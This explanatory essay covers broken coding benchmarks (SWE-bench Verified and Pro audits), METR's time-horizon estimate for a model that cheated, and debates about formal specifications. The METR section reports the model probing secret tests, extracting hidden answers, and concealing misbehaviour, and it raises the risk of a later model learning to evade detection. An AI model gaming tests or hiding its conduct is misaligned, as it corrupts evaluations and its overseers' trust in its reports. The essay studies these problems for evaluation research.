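OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems, although three experts had screened every problem in 2024 to remove such flaws.

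Most of the flaws made the tests reject programs that met the description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so a correct solution that used another name failed.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. One description described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes for two other faults. The project's maintainers had wanted all three fixed, so this is partly a gap between the objective and the specification.

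The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. We can't apply it to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. The audit could also reveal little about tests that accept wrong programs, because models tend to pass those.

False rejections can make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that has seen the published fix can guess what an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from a later version of the software.

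Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best score over six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, but a developer who picks the highest-scoring model may be partly selecting for memory of published answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter selected 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

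This audit also found false acceptances. Some tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the others would score only 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the top score of 80.3% came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 14.4 points. We don't know how many of these points came from incomplete fixes, guesses or memory.

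### Measuring a model that cheats

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

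In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it treats such attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
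| Leave it out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The specification required the model to solve each task within the rules, but a check of only the final result would have accepted runs that broke them. This difference between the specification and the check changes the estimate more than twentyfold.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Even the lowest figure counts any cheating METR missed as a success. METR had to rely on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

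METR detected cheating at a higher rate than it had seen in any other public model with the same kind of agent software, though it thinks prompts and task wording can also affect the rate. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI caught internal incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour and shared them with METR. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer such incidents, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that the model behaves better or that the check has stopped working.

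OpenAI, an interested party, had the right to review METR's own report and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result of the review.

In several real incidents, agents got past the limits of their test environments and caused harm beyond a misleading score.

### Do specifications exist?

These cases all involve something that people managed to write down, at least roughly. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, thinks this is unusual. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that most software has no precise, coherent specification to verify, and that in many cases nobody could write one.

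Galois accepts that some systems are easy to specify, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of operating systems. Each has a clear boundary, and its designers and users agree on what it should do. We basically know how to verify GCC, a widely used compiler, although doing so would be extremely expensive. We don't know what statement to prove for a web browser.

PDF has proved hard to formalise even though it has a well-maintained standard. People blame their PDF reader when a file doesn't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois spent several years trying to formalise PDF and found that most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Its specification matched neither what existing readers do nor an agreed view of what they should do. A reader could satisfy such a specification and still reject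 files that its users consider fine.

Making proofs easier to produce would not solve this problem. Galois expects that AI may soon let people verify every compiler quickly, but that they will then get stuck because they can't say what they want from other systems. A general AI assistant seems much closer to a web browser than to a compiler in how hard it is to specify, so Galois's argument applies strongly to AI objectives.

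In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) reply in effect that a specification can be useful long before it is complete. They recommend writing one that a computer can run to decide whether an observed behaviour is allowed. The retailer could have a program add up the payments in every test and raise an alarm if the total exceeds $100. It could then generate millions of random claims without anyone writing down the right payment for each. If it later wanted more assurance, it could try to prove that the rule always holds.

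Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod also argue that writing a precise specification exposes unsettled questions while people can still answer them. For example, one stage of the GCC compiler assumes that it matters where a pointer (a memory address) came from, which is incompatible with a later stage that treats pointers as plain numbers. They say that PDF, too, lacked an early specification and has mismatches that are now expensive or infeasible to repair. This is a good reason to specify new systems early, but doing so wouldn't make people who want different things agree.

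Memory safety is the best example of a partial specification that works. Roughly, it requires that a program never use memory it has no right to use. The talk *Downgrading semantics of memory safety* cites 2019 and 2021 reports from Microsoft and Google that attribute about 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory faults. A 2025 article, *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, argues that the technologies for strong memory safety, including safer programming languages and protection built into hardware, are now good enough to build standards on.

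Galois agrees that Rust's memory-safety guarantee is a useful specification and that test cases are useful partial ones. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title "Specifications Don't Exist" suggests, and is mainly about how much partial specifications can achieve.

Memory safety is an unusually favourable case for a universal check because people can state it without saying what a program is for, so the same rule applies to a browser, a compiler and a refund agent. "Never mislead a customer" is different because whether a message is misleading depends on what the customer knows and wants. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod also expect that if people fixed memory safety, other problems would quickly become prominent. A memory-safe refund agent can still split a $900 claim into nine smaller claims.

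### How representative are the known cases?

A bug in verified software is more newsworthy than ten years without one. The title of the lean-zip article mentions the bug, although its writer considers the lack of faults in the verified code more remarkable. Companies advertise their own successes and their competitors' failures. Accounts of projects that didn't work out are rarer, though Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* is mostly about what doesn't work.

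A systematic survey reduces this problem. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) examines verified systems in use and whether verification is practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects. But a survey of deployed systems leaves out projects abandoned before deployment, so it can't measure how often attempts at verification succeed.

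Sixteen bugs in three prototypes also don't give a failure rate for verified software, because we don't know how many verified systems exist, how long each has run or how hard anyone has looked for faults. The prototypes may differ from finished products, which more people test and use.

In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list reply to Fonseca and colleagues' results, Jones (2017) argues that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques. He asks which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The absence of protocol bugs in the three prototypes doesn't show that verification is that technique, since the same effort spent on testing might have removed those bugs too.

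A long period of trouble-free use is also hard to interpret. Symons and Horner argue that ordinary statistical inference requires errors to behave like random variables, and that we can't assume this of all software. The 3/n rule avoids this objection because its randomness comes from how the retailer draws its test claims, not from the program. The objection applies more strongly to records of ordinary use, because nobody drew those inputs at random. If customers stop filing complicated claims after the agent mishandles a few, its record will improve even though the agent hasn't changed.
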